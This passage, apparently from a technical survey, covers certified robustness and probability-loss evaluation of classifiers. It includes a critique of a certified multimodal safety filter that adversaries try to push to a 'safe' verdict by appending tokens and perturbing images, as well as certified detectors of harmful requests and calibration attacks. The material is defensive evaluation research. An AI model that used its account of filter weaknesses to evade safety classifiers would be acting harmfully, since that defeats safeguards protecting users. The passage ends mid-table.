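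These figures ignore sampling error. Kumar and colleagues account for it with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which guarantees with probability at least 1 − α that all the measured shares are within √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) of their true values. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this margin is 0.0062. The classifier that always scores 0.55 then has a certified radius of about 1.17σ at τ = 0.5 instead of an infinite one. This is about ten times the radius provable from the average alone with a comparable allowance for sampling error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the distribution also gave significantly larger certified radii than using the average.

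### A safety filter with a threshold of 0.0046 percent

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) certifies a safety filter that reads text and an image together. The base filter is LLaVAGuard, a vision-language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe". The test inputs come from a collection of hateful memes, and the filter considers each input's text and image safe separately but unsafe together, such as a friendly caption that becomes an insult next to a certain picture. To get a "safe" verdict, the adversary may append up to d tokens (words or parts of words) to the text and change the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to r.

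The method adds Gaussian noise to the image and, in the part of the text where an adversary can append tokens, replaces each token by a random one with probability 0.25. Separate certificates for text and image would not cover an attack on both, because changing the text reduces the margin that protects the image. Delattre and colleagues therefore repeat the Gaussian argument for both at once. They multiply the likelihood ratios of text and image, find the cut-off at which the worst base filter still labels a share p of the noisy copies unsafe, and calculate the share that filter labels unsafe after the attack.

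They use n = 10,000, α = 0.01 and τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Here τ applies to the share of noisy copies labelled unsafe, so the smoothed filter flags an input if more than about one copy in 21,700 is unsafe. The averages were:

| Method | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The average image radius of 3.76 in the last row assumes one appended token, so it cannot be combined with the average text budget of 3.07. In a separate comparison with the same text noise, the average radius at the largest certified number of tokens was 3.21. The averages cover only 100 inputs, chosen because at least one method could certify something about them. If the adversary may replace any token instead of only appending tokens, the average text budget falls from 3.07 to 0.33.

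Most of the average image radius of 3.99 comes from the low threshold, τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Delattre and colleagues report results for image noise of σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and only σ = 1 can produce this average, because the sampling cap for σ = 0.5 is 3.6. Since Φ⁻¹(4.6 × 10⁻⁵) is −3.91, the radius at σ = 1 for image noise alone is Φ⁻¹(p) + 3.91. An input with a radius of 3.99 therefore has a p of only about 0.53, and its radius would be 0.08 at τ = 0.5.

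An input counts as provably unsafe if at least four of 10,000 noisy copies receive "unsafe" votes. Four votes give a lower confidence bound on p of 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, while three give 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, just below τ. With 100 unsafe votes and 9,900 safe ones, the certified image radius is about 1.5. These counts contradict the argument by Delattre and colleagues that a large number of samples must still come out unsafe to maintain the certificate. They also call the threshold conservative, which is true only in the sense that the filter flags an input on very little evidence.

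This could cause many false alarms. Suppose the base filter wrongly labels a small share of the noisy copies of a harmless input unsafe. If the smoothed filter compares the raw share of votes with τ, one vote is enough to flag the input, because 1/10,000 is already more than 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. If it uses the lower confidence bound, it takes four. The chance of a false alarm is then:

| Noisy copies wrongly labelled unsafe | One vote is enough | Four votes needed |
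|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

A base filter that correctly classifies 99.9 percent of the noisy copies of every harmless input would therefore flag nearly all harmless inputs once it is smoothed. The certified averages don't show whether LLaVAGuard does better, because they include only inputs that the base filter already labels unsafe. On such a test set, a filter that labels everything unsafe would have an image radius of 7.2, nearly twice the best average in the table.

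An attack on 20 examples illustrates how much the outcome depends on τ. The average "safe" figure was 74 percent when perturbations were as large as the certified budgets and 90 percent when they were four tokens larger. The paper defines this figure as the share of trials that crossed the decision threshold, but then compares it with the 99.995 percent needed to defeat the filter. That comparison makes sense only if the figure is the share of noisy copies labelled safe. If so, the filter withstood the attack at τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, but a majority-vote filter would have let the average attacked input through.

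The comparison with an earlier method, which classifies random subsets of the text and image, also seems to use a different threshold. With half of the content kept, the average share of unsafe votes was 0.12, yet Delattre and colleagues count none of the 100 inputs as above τ. If every input were below τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the average would be too. The count would make sense if the threshold were one half.

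### Where the threshold came from

Delattre and colleagues took their τ from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, who certified text-only detectors of harmful requests. To choose a threshold, Chen and colleagues made 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of harmless prompts. When the detector flagged none of a prompt's copies, the upper bound on that prompt's false-alarm probability, at 99 percent confidence, was

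1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

The threshold is the smallest false-alarm probability that 100,000 samples can rule out. Chen and colleagues caution that the bound holds for each prompt separately and that they chose τ on the same prompts, so the bound does not establish a false-alarm rate for harmless inputs in general. They also instructed their detectors to answer "safe" whenever a request was unclear.

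The number means less for a different filter with different noise, and 10,000 samples are too few to check it. Even if none of a harmless input's 10,000 copies is flagged, the upper bound is still 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, ten times τ. The image-and-text filter can therefore certify inputs as unsafe with this many samples, but never as safe.

Text certificates need such a low threshold because changing a token is a much bigger step than changing a pixel slightly. Suppose the noise masks each token with probability β, and an adversary has changed d tokens. With probability β^d the noise masks all of them, and the noisy copies of the original and the altered text are then identical. In all other cases the worst possible detector could label the altered text safe. The share of unsafe votes after the attack is therefore at least

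p − (1 − β^d).

Even with p = 1, this is only β^d. For β = 0.1, that is 0.1 after one changed token, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. At τ = 0.5 it is impossible to certify even one changed token, however good the detector. Chen and colleagues calculated the average number of token changes they could certify at several thresholds, using 50 harmful requests and three detectors. They tried both masking and random replacement, with a million noisy copies per request:

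| τ | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The detectors flagged about 95 percent of the noisy copies on average, so the zeros do not mean that the detectors were fragile. The same 95 percent gives a radius of 1.6σ at τ = 0.5 for a Gaussian certificate on images. For text, however, the proof must allow for the worst case on every copy in which a changed token remains visible. Tighter certificates would need more information about the detector than p.

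A larger certified budget isn't always desirable for text, because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens someone could change in each request before it might lose its harmful meaning, and the average was 2.12. In one configuration, GPT-4o, a large language model, filled in the masked words before the detector judged the text, and the average certified budget was 2.76. GPT-4o could apparently guess the harmful words from context, so the detector kept flagging requests whose harmful words were gone. Some of the decisions certified not to change should have changed, as with the digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

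## Worst-case probability losses and their link to thresholds

Robust accuracy at τ depends on which side of τ a worst-case score falls, but not on how far away it is. Probability losses depend on how far the score is from the label. The log loss, also called cross-entropy, is −log s for a positive example and −log(1 − s) for a negative one, where log is the natural logarithm. The Brier score is (1 − s)² for a positive and s² for a negative. Evaluators average either loss over the test set, and lower is better.

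The worst-case loss of an example is the highest loss at any point in its perturbation set. Both losses grow as the score moves away from the label, so the worst case occurs at the score farthest from the label. For a positive example this is the lowest score, and the worst-case log loss is −log(min s(x′)). An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and a certificate gives an upper bound, whereas for robust accuracy the bounds are reversed.

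A large rise in loss need not come with a changed decision, and a small one may. Here are two positive examples at τ = 0.5:

| Clean score → worst-case score | Log loss | Brier score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 → 0.51 | 0.001 → 0.673 | 0.000 → 0.240 | holds |
| 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.673 → 0.713 | 0.240 → 0.260 | flips |

The mean worst-case log loss limits how many decisions can fail, but only loosely. A positive example fails at τ only if its worst-case log loss exceeds −log τ, so the share of positives that fail is at most their mean worst-case log loss divided by −log τ. If the mean is 0.1, at most 14 percent of positives fail at τ = 0.5, but the limit rises to 95 percent at τ = 0.9, which is almost no guarantee.

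### Averaging the cost of decisions over thresholds

Averaging over thresholds makes the link between loss and decisions exact. Suppose again that a false alarm costs c, a miss costs 1 − c, and the operator sets the threshold at c. An evaluator who does not know c can average the cost over values of c from a to b. Flores and colleagues (2025) spread c evenly in log-odds, so the step from 0.01 to 0.1 counts about as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.92. They proved that the average cost is then the log loss of the scores clipped to [a, b], up to a constant and a scale factor.

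For a positive example with score s, the decision costs 1 − c at every threshold above s and nothing at the others. A small step dc in the threshold covers dc / (c(1 − c)) in log-odds. The total cost is therefore the integral of (1 − c) / (c(1 − c)), or 1/c, from the clipped score up to b:

log b − log(clipped s).

A negative example costs c at every threshold up to s. The integral of 1/(1 − c) from a to the clipped score is

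log(1 − a) − log(1 − clipped s).

Dividing these totals by the width of the range in log-odds, log(b/(1 − b)) − log(a/(1 − a)), gives averages. The terms log b and log(1 − a) are the same for every classifier.

With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and s = 0.3, a positive example has a total cost of log(0.9/0.3) = log 3, or 1.10. The width is log 9 + log 9 = log 81, or 4.39, so the average cost is exactly 0.25. (The published theorem leaves out the minus signs of the log loss, which would make this cost −0.25.)

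Spreading c evenly on the ordinary probability scale gives the Brier score instead. The integral of 1 − c from the clipped s to b is ½[(1 − clipped s)² − (1 − b)²], so the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is half the Brier score. Flores and colleagues trace this full-range result to work from 1966, although their formula omits the half. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) uses the general form, in which each weighting of the thresholds defines a loss. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log loss.

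That second weight is 101 at c = 0.01 and 4 at c = 0.5, so extreme thresholds can dominate an unclipped log loss. A positive example with a worst-case score of 0.0001 has a log loss of 9.2, and three quarters of that loss comes from thresholds below 0.1, which makes it irrelevant if no operator would set a threshold that low.

An evaluator can also use the link to estimate a loss from yes-or-no decisions, without seeing any scores. For each positive example, the evaluator draws a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and records 2(1 − t) if the decision is negative, or 0 if it is positive. The expected value is the Brier score. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) shows that the variance from drawing t is at most 1/3. For the log loss, the evaluator would record 1/t for each negative decision, and the variance has no upper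 limit, reaching 78 at a score of 0.01.

### One perturbation is worst at every threshold

Under attack, an evaluator can either find the single perturbation with the highest loss averaged over thresholds, or find the worst perturbation at each threshold and average those losses. The second number is never smaller, because the adversary can choose a different perturbation at each threshold. With two classes, the two numbers are equal.

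To see why, take a positive example and let x* be the input in its perturbation set with the lowest score. If any permitted input scores below a threshold c, then x* does too. At every threshold, x* therefore costs at least as much as any other permitted input. The average of the worst-case costs is then the average cost of x*, which the formula above gives as

(log b − log(clipped min s(x′))) / width.

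The same argument works for a negative example with the highest score. (If no input reaches the lowest or highest score exactly, inputs that come arbitrarily close give the same average.) Over a test set in which a share π of the examples are positive, the worst-case clipped log loss, less its constant and divided by the width, is the average over c of

π(1 − c)(1 − robust true positive rate) + (1 − π)c(1 − robust true negative rate),

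with both rates measured at the threshold c. If an attack lowers a positive example's score from 0.8 to 0.3, its average cost over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 rises from 0.03 to 0.25. The clipped loss therefore summarizes a whole series of robust rates, and one attack or certificate per example is enough to bound it.

In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) used the absolute difference between score and label as the loss. The worst case of this loss equals the adversarial error rate averaged over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, with all errors weighted equally. They proved that applying a threshold to an optimal score function can give a classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy.

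The equality can fail with three classes. Suppose a system sends each message to a separate team for every class with a probability of at least c, and each wrong referral adds a loss of c. The true class is A, and the adversary can make the probabilities of A, B and C either (0.4, 0.6, 0) or (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). At c = 0.5, the first causes one wrong referral and the second causes none. At c = 0.25, the first still causes one but the second causes two, so the worst perturbation depends on the threshold. Averaged over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss is at most 0.18 if the adversary must use the same perturbation at every threshold, but 0.24 if it can choose again at each one.

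This cannot happen with two classes, because lowering one probability raises the other by the same amount. With three classes, the adversary can also choose how to divide the remaining probability. The equality still holds if the only decision is whether the true class reaches the threshold, because the input with the lowest probability for that class is then the worst at every threshold.

### Attacks that change the confidence but not the label

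With many classes, an attack can lower the top class's probability far before another class overtakes it. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) gives the example of a photograph of a Samoyed dog. After a perturbation of size 0.03, the network still labelled it correctly, but with a confidence of only 2.3 percent, which is a log loss of 3.8. The top class among K has a probability of at least 1/K, so a correct prediction can have a log loss of up to log K. This limit is 6.9 for 1,000 classes and 0.69 for two.

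Researchers usually measure the damage with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four attacks that may change the confidence but must leave the predicted class alone. The attacks make small random changes to an image and keep those that help, using only the model's outputs. The results below are for a network with 88.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100:

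| Attack | Calibration error | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Raise confidence | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Lower confidence | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Move confidence to a random target | 0.558 | 0.514 |
| Lower it on correct predictions, raise it on wrong ones | 0.606 | 0.502 |

Accuracy was 88.1 percent in every row, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have noticed nothing. Raising confidence did less harm than lowering it because most predictions were correct anyway. It also took more queries. From a confidence of about 90 percent, a ten-point drop took 8.5 queries on average and a rise to 99 percent took 36.5, perhaps partly because the rise is about three times as large in log-odds.

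The attacks were also harder to detect than ordinary ones. One detector distinguished images altered by ordinary attacks from clean images with an AUC of 100 percent. Its AUC was 70.5 percent for the attacks that lowered confidence and 52.3 percent, close to guessing, for those that raised it.

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised the calibration error of an ImageNet network from 3.70 to 47.23 percent at a perturbation radius of 2/255, again without changing any predicted class. The strongest of their four attacks raised the calibration error of an adversarially trained network only from 9.03 to 13.54 percent. Another, which raises confidence in the predicted class, lowered that network's calibration error to 0.91 percent, presumably because the network had been underconfident.

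A perturbation can lower the calibration error, so a low value under one attack is weak evidence of robustness. The error is also zero for a classifier that gives every input the true share of positives as its score, even if that classifier is useless for decisions. The log loss and Brier score penalize such a classifier.

The same kind of attack works outside image classification. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts confidence-raising and confidence-lowering attacks to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests attacks on language models that state their confidence in words. One method of eliciting that confidence was much better calibrated than the others, but attacks changed its answers and confidence more.

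### Certified Brier score and calibration error

Emde and colleagues also bounded how much an attack can worsen the Brier score. They use a smoothed classifier for which, under any perturbation of an image within an ℓ2 radius, the predicted class is guaranteed not to change and the confidence is guaranteed to stay between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. Their version of the Brier score uses the squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct prediction, or 0 for a wrong one. In the worst case, this is (1 − l)² for a correct prediction and u² for a wrong one. For example, a correct prediction with a confidence of 0.9 and a range from 0.7 to 0.97 contributes 0.01 without an attack and at most 0.09 with one.

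The calibration error is harder to bound because it depends on all the predictions in a bin together. Suppose one correct and one wrong prediction can each have any confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, and a single bin covers that range. The Brier score is worst when the correct prediction has confidence 0.6 and the wrong one has 0.9. Mean confidence is then 0.75 and accuracy is 0.5, so the calibration error is 0.25. If both have confidence 0.9, the Brier score is lower but the calibration error is 0.40. With many bins, the adversary can also move predictions from one bin to another.

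Emde and colleagues write this as an optimization problem, in which each prediction gets a bin and a confidence within its range, and solve it approximately. They call the result the approximate certified calibration error. The solver may miss the true maximum, so this figure is the worst value the search found rather than a guaranteed upper bound. Their Brier bound is a certificate and holds whenever the smoothing guarantees hold.

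They then fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on perturbations chosen to worsen calibration. The table compares the best results of this method with ordinary adversarial training, among networks within three percentage points of the highest certified accuracy:

| ℓ2 radius | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 83–86% | 74–78% | 56–59% | 35–38% |
| Calibration error, ordinary | 10.9% | 27.8% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
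| Calibration error, fine-tuned | 10.1% | 27.2% | 42.2% | 47.1% |
| Certified Brier score, ordinary | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.289 | 0.363 |
| Certified Brier score, fine-tuned | 0.088 | 0.107 | 0.209 | 0.249 |

Fine-tuning helped at the larger radii, but with a calibration error of 47 percent, confidence is still a poor guide to accuracy. The figures also cover only images whose predicted class the method can certify at the given radius. This excludes the images with the least stable predictions, so the figures should always appear next to certified accuracy.

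*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) bounds the calibration error in each bin of an existing classifier's predictions without smoothing. The bound is the sum of three terms: the error measured on clean data, an allowance for sampling, and the perturbation radius times the steepest confidence gradient among the bin's images. On eight medical image datasets, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the bound held in 90 to 99 percent of bins under five kinds of perturbation. It held in far fewer bins on three datasets whose test images differed from the calibration images.

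I would not call this a certificate, because the gradient at an image gives the slope only at that point, and the confidence may fall faster elsewhere in the perturbation set. The sampling allowance also doesn't cover an attack that lowers accuracy by changing the predicted class.

### The loss that no classifier can avoid

Some of the worst-case loss comes from the data and the size of ε, whatever the classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, calculate the minimum for a two-class dataset. If the perturbation sets of a positive and a negative example overlap, the adversary can turn both into the same input. A classifier has to give that input a single score s. Let q be the lowest probability that an example's true class can have under attack. Then q is at most s for the positive and at most 1 − s for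 the negative, so

q(positive) + q(negative) ≤ 1.

Bhagoji and colleagues connect every such pair in a graph and find the values of q that minimize the average of −log q under these constraints. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can find the exact minimum. They also prove that some classifier attains it.

For a single overlapping pair, the best values are one half each and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If one positive overlaps with two negatives that don't overlap with any other positive, the best choice is q = 1/3 for the positive and 2/3 for each negative, which gives an average loss of 0.637. With equal numbers in both classes, the minimum never exceeds log 2, because a classifier that always outputs one half has that loss.

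They applied this to pairs of classes from three image datasets, with 5,000 training images per class and an ℓ2 adversary. The minimum was zero up to a radius of about 3 for handwritten digits and about 4 for CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they compared it with the training losses of networks under a strong attack:

| | ε = 4.6 | ε = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any classifier | 0.305 | 0.401 |
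| Adversarial training | 0.349 | 0.451 |
| Adversarial training with softened labels | 0.326 | 0.419 |

The softened labels come from the optimal values of q. At ε = 4.6, they closed about half of the gap between adversarial training and the minimum. At least 0.305 of the loss of 0.349 was unavoidable on those images. Without the minimum, a reader might have blamed the whole loss on poor training.

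A minimum of zero is much less informative. It means no perturbation sets overlap in this sample, and the classifier that attains it may do badly on new images. Adding images creates more overlaps and raises the minimum.

### Choosing between a loss and a count

When the threshold is known, robust true positive and true negative rates at that threshold directly measure what the operator needs to know, while a probability loss can be misleading. Sharma proves that no fixed multiple of a loss with bounded weights, such as the Brier score, can bound the excess decision loss at a single threshold. Suppose the true probability is 0.49, the score is 0.51 and τ = 0.5. The wrong score adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score but 0.01 to the expected decision loss, which is 25 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as both values approach 0.5 at the same rate.

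When the threshold is uncertain, a clipped loss over the plausible range is usually better than a count at an arbitrary τ. Restricting the loss to that range can change which model scores best. Flores and colleagues compared four breast cancer models over the disputed treatment thresholds, from 1.66 to 3 percent. A model trained for a 2 percent threshold had the worst ordinary log loss, 0.193 against 0.155 or 0.156 for the others. Over the range that doctors might use, it had the best clipped loss, 0.0123 against 0.0153. That comparison involved no adversary, but the robust version of the theorem allows the same comparison with worst-case scores. However, a clipped loss ignores differences between scores outside the range, which affects whether it rewards truthful probabilities.

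A full loss makes sense when the probability itself has consequences. Emde and colleagues give the example of a lender that sets interest rates from the estimated risk of default. An attack that moves that estimate from 2 to 8 percent costs someone money even if the lender approves the loan either way, but a count of changed approvals would not include it.

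## What probability floors and clipping do to each score

Many systems never output a score of exactly 0 or 1. Before reporting a score, they raise very small probabilities to a floor η and often lower very large ones to a matching ceiling. This can leave a robustness metric unchanged or make it meaningless, depending on the metric, the threshold τ and how the system applies the floor.

### Why floors exist

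The usual reason for clipping is the log loss, whose average over a whole test set is infinite if a classifier gives even one positive example a probability of 0. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, had this problem with isotonic regression, a calibration method that turns raw scores into probabilities with a rising step function. If the lowest-scoring calibration examples are all negative, the lowest step is exactly 0, and any positive test example on that step makes the log loss infinite. On a small part of a standard income dataset, isotonic regression had an infinite log loss with all six learning algorithms they tried, but with five of the six it had a better Brier score than Platt scaling, which fits a smooth logistic curve. They called clipping an ad hoc solution and relied on the Brier score instead.

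Most evaluators clip probabilities, but at very different values. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combines the votes of many language models into one probability and clips it to [0.001, 0.999]. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a floor of 10⁻⁶. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts readable rules from groups of decision trees, uses a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for the probability of the true class. PyTorch, a neural network library, instead limits each logarithm to at least −100, partly because an infinite loss would also put an infinite term in the gradient.

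Defaults can change between software versions. According to the documentation page *sklearn.metrics.log loss*, version 1.2 of the machine-learning library scikit-learn replaced a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ with the machine precision of the predicted probabilities, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 10⁻⁷ in single precision. The old floor didn't keep single-precision probabilities below 1, because 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ rounds to exactly 1 in that format.

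Floors also arise because many language model interfaces return probabilities only for the few most likely next tokens. If a safety filter's "unsafe" token is not on the list, the evaluator has no score and may fill in a small constant. The true score cannot exceed either the smallest listed probability or one minus the sum of the listed probabilities. Suppose five listed probabilities add up to 0.998 and the smallest is 0.001. The missing score is then at most 0.001, so any constant below 0.01 gives the correct negative decision at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.0005, the true score could be on either side, and the decision depends on the constant.

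### Three ways to apply a floor

- **Clipping** to [η, 1 − η] replaces a score below η by η and a score above 1 − η by 1 − η. It leaves all other scores alone.
- **Uniform mixing** replaces s by (1 − λ)s + λ/2, a weighted average of the score and one half.
- **Flooring with renormalisation** raises every class probability below η to η, then divides all of them by their new total so that they add up to 1.

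With λ = 2η, mixing has the same lowest and highest scores as clipping. For two classes, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.02, the results are:

| Original score | Clipping | Mixing | Flooring and renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0149 | 0.00995 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.9 |
| 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.9851 | 0.99005 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9901 |

Clipping erases all differences beyond its limits. Mixing keeps the order of the scores but changes every score except 0.5. Renormalising two classes is almost the same as clipping, but small differences remain and the lowest possible score is η/(1 + η), slightly below the nominal floor.

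### When clipping leaves every decision unchanged

Clipping preserves the decision for every possible score exactly when

η < τ ≤ 1 − η.

To show that the condition is sufficient, suppose η < τ ≤ 1 − η. If s ≥ τ, clipping can lower the score only to 1 − η, which is still at least τ. If s < τ, clipping can raise the score only to η, which is still below τ. To show that the condition is necessary, suppose it fails. If τ ≤ η, every clipped score is at least τ, so every input is positive. If τ > 1 − η, no clipped score reaches τ, so no input is positive.

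The argument applies to each input in a perturbation set, so within this range clipping also preserves robust accuracy, both robust rates, decision stability and the distance to the nearest crossing. An evaluator can attack the original scores and clip the worst score afterwards. Attacking the clipped scores may find fewer failures, because the gradient is zero wherever clipping applies, but the true robust accuracy is the same.

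The condition treats the two ends differently because the rule s ≥ τ counts a tie as positive. With η = 0.01, a threshold of 0.99 works as it did before clipping, but a threshold of 0.01 makes every score positive. Under the rule s > τ, a threshold of 0.01 would work as before and a threshold of 0.99 would make every score negative. A threshold equal to the ceiling is risky in practice because of rounding. Single precision stores 0.9 as about 0.89999998, so a single-precision score clipped at 0.9 falls below a double-precision threshold of 0.9.

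When the threshold lies outside the clipping range, the metrics can be high even though the classifier makes the same decision in every case. Suppose 1 percent of payments are fraudulent, a bank blocks payments that score at least τ = 0.96, and a new software version starts clipping scores to [0.05, 0.95]. No score can reach the threshold, so the system stops blocking payments. Decision stability rises to 100 percent and robust accuracy to 99 percent, as they would for any detector that never flags a payment. A threshold at or below the floor has the opposite effect, because every case is flagged. For example, a doctor who prescribes tamoxifen at a risk of 2 percent or more would prescribe it to every woman if the risk model had a floor of 0.02.

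A calibration method can impose a probability floor even if the user doesn't set one. Vovk and colleagues propose a version of isotonic regression that adds the test example to the calibration set, once as a negative and once as a positive, and merges the two resulting probabilities. They prove that the merged probability is never below 1/(k + 2), where k is the number of negative calibration examples. This floor prevents infinite losses, but it can be higher than the decision threshold. With 98 negatives, it is 0.01. At the threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ in the certified safety filters, the method would label every input positive unless the calibration set had more than about 21,700 negatives.

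### Mixing moves the crossing point

A mixed score reaches τ when (1 − λ)s + λ/2 ≥ τ, that is, when

s ≥ (τ − λ/2) / (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9, the original score must reach 0.85/0.9 ≈ 0.944. At τ = 0.1 an original score of 0.056 is enough, and at τ = 0.5 the required score is still 0.5. Above τ = 0.95 no input can be classified as positive.

Suppose an attack can lower a fraudulent payment's score to 0.92 but no further. At τ = 0.9 the payment counts as robust, but mixing lowers its worst-case score to 0.878, so it no longer does. If an attack can raise a legitimate payment's score to at most 0.92, mixing changes the worst-case result from a false alarm to a correct decision. For thresholds above one half, mixing can therefore only lower the robust true positive rate and raise the robust true negative rate. For thresholds below one half, the reverse is true.

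Mixing applies the same increasing function to every score, so an operator can recover all the original decisions by moving the threshold from τ to (1 − λ)τ + λ/2, here from 0.9 to 0.86.

### Renormalising depends on the other classes

Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 to two of them and zero to the other eight. A floor of 0.01 adds 0.08 to the sum, so renormalising divides everything by 1.08 and the top probability falls to 0.833. A system with τ = 0.85 would act on the original output but not on the new one. Clipping without renormalising would leave the top probability at 0.90, but the ten values would add up to 1.08.

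The effect grows with the number of classes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a floor of 10⁻⁶ can add almost 0.1 to the sum of a language model's probabilities, and renormalizing then lowers a top probability of 0.90 to about 0.82.

With three or more classes, no change of threshold undoes this, because the divisor depends on how the remaining probability is spread. It also changes which perturbation is worst. Suppose an adversary attacking the ten-class system can choose between two inputs:

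| Top class | Other nine classes | Top class after renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.0144 each | 0.87 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 for one, 0 for the rest | 0.815 |

The first input has the lower original probability, so an attack on the original output would select it, and the decision would appear to hold at τ = 0.85. After renormalisation, the second input has the lower probability, and the decision fails.

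For thresholds above η, renormalising can only turn positive decisions into negative ones, because it never raises a class from η or below to above η. The divisor is at most 1 + (K − 1)η for K classes, so a certificate that the original probability stays at or above τ(1 + (K − 1)η) also covers the renormalised system. In the example, that means proving that the original probability stays at or above 0.927 instead of 0.85. The class with the largest probability remains the largest if it started above η, so systems that act only on the top class are unaffected in that case.

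### Caps on margins and losses

Clipping keeps the log-odds between −log((1 − η)/η) and log((1 − η)/η), which are ±4.6 for η = 0.01. An attack that lowers an input's log-odds from 10 to 5 brings it halfway to a threshold of 0.5, but the clipped log-odds stay at 4.6. Computing the distance to the nearest crossing from clipped log-odds also gives too small a value. For a logistic classifier with ‖w‖₁ = 3, an input with log-odds of 10 is 3.33 from the crossing at τ = 0.5, but the clipped log-odds give 1.53.

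After clipping, the worst-case log loss lies between −log(1 − η) and −log η, which are about 0.01 and 4.6 for η = 0.01. Even a perfect classifier therefore has a small loss.

The choice of floor can decide which of two detectors looks better. Suppose two detectors face the same attack on 100 fraudulent payments. Detector A has a worst-case score of 0.95 on 98 of them and exactly 0 on two. Detector B has 0.95 on 80 and 0.3 on 20. At τ = 0.5 the robust true positive rates are 98 and 80 percent, whatever the floor. The mean worst-case log losses depend on whose convention the evaluator follows:

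| Convention | Largest possible loss | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.001 (Li) | 6.9 | 0.188 | 0.282 |
| Floor of 10⁻⁶ (*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*) | 13.8 | 0.327 | 0.282 |
| Floor of 10⁻¹⁵ (*RCProb*) | 34.5 | 0.741 | 0.282 |
| Logarithm at least −100 (PyTorch) | 100 | 2.05 | 0.282 |

Detector A scores better than detector B in the first row and worse in the others. Clipped log loss averages decision losses over the thresholds between η and 1 − η. A lower floor therefore includes more thresholds close to zero, where detector B catches every payment and detector A still misses two.

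Real comparisons can be just as sensitive. Li reports a log loss of 0.006 for a panel of 174 judges and 0.013 for the five most accurate ones, on test sets of about 930 pairs. With a floor of 0.001, a single wrong answer at the floor adds 6.9/930, or 0.0074, which is slightly more than the whole gap. With a floor of 10⁻⁶ it would add twice as much. (Li averages over 100 random splits of the data, which makes the comparison steadier but does not remove the dependence on the floor.)

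The Brier score needs no floor, and clipping changes any example's score by less than 2η. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* uses a wider family of bounded losses, which weight each threshold c by c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). With α = 2 and β = 4, most of the weight falls on thresholds around one quarter. The loss is then at most 1/30 for a miss and 1/60 for a false alarm, even at scores of exactly 0 and 1. An evaluator more concerned about misses could use such a loss instead of choosing a floor.

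### Ties at the ceiling

Clipping gives every score above 1 − η the same value, so the AUC comes to depend on how the evaluator counts ties. In the earlier example of a worst-case AUC, the positives scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and an attack raised the negatives to 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65. Clipping to [0.1, 0.9] turns four of the nine pairs into ties:

| | Pairs won | Ties | AUC, half credit for ties | AUC, no credit for ties |
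|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
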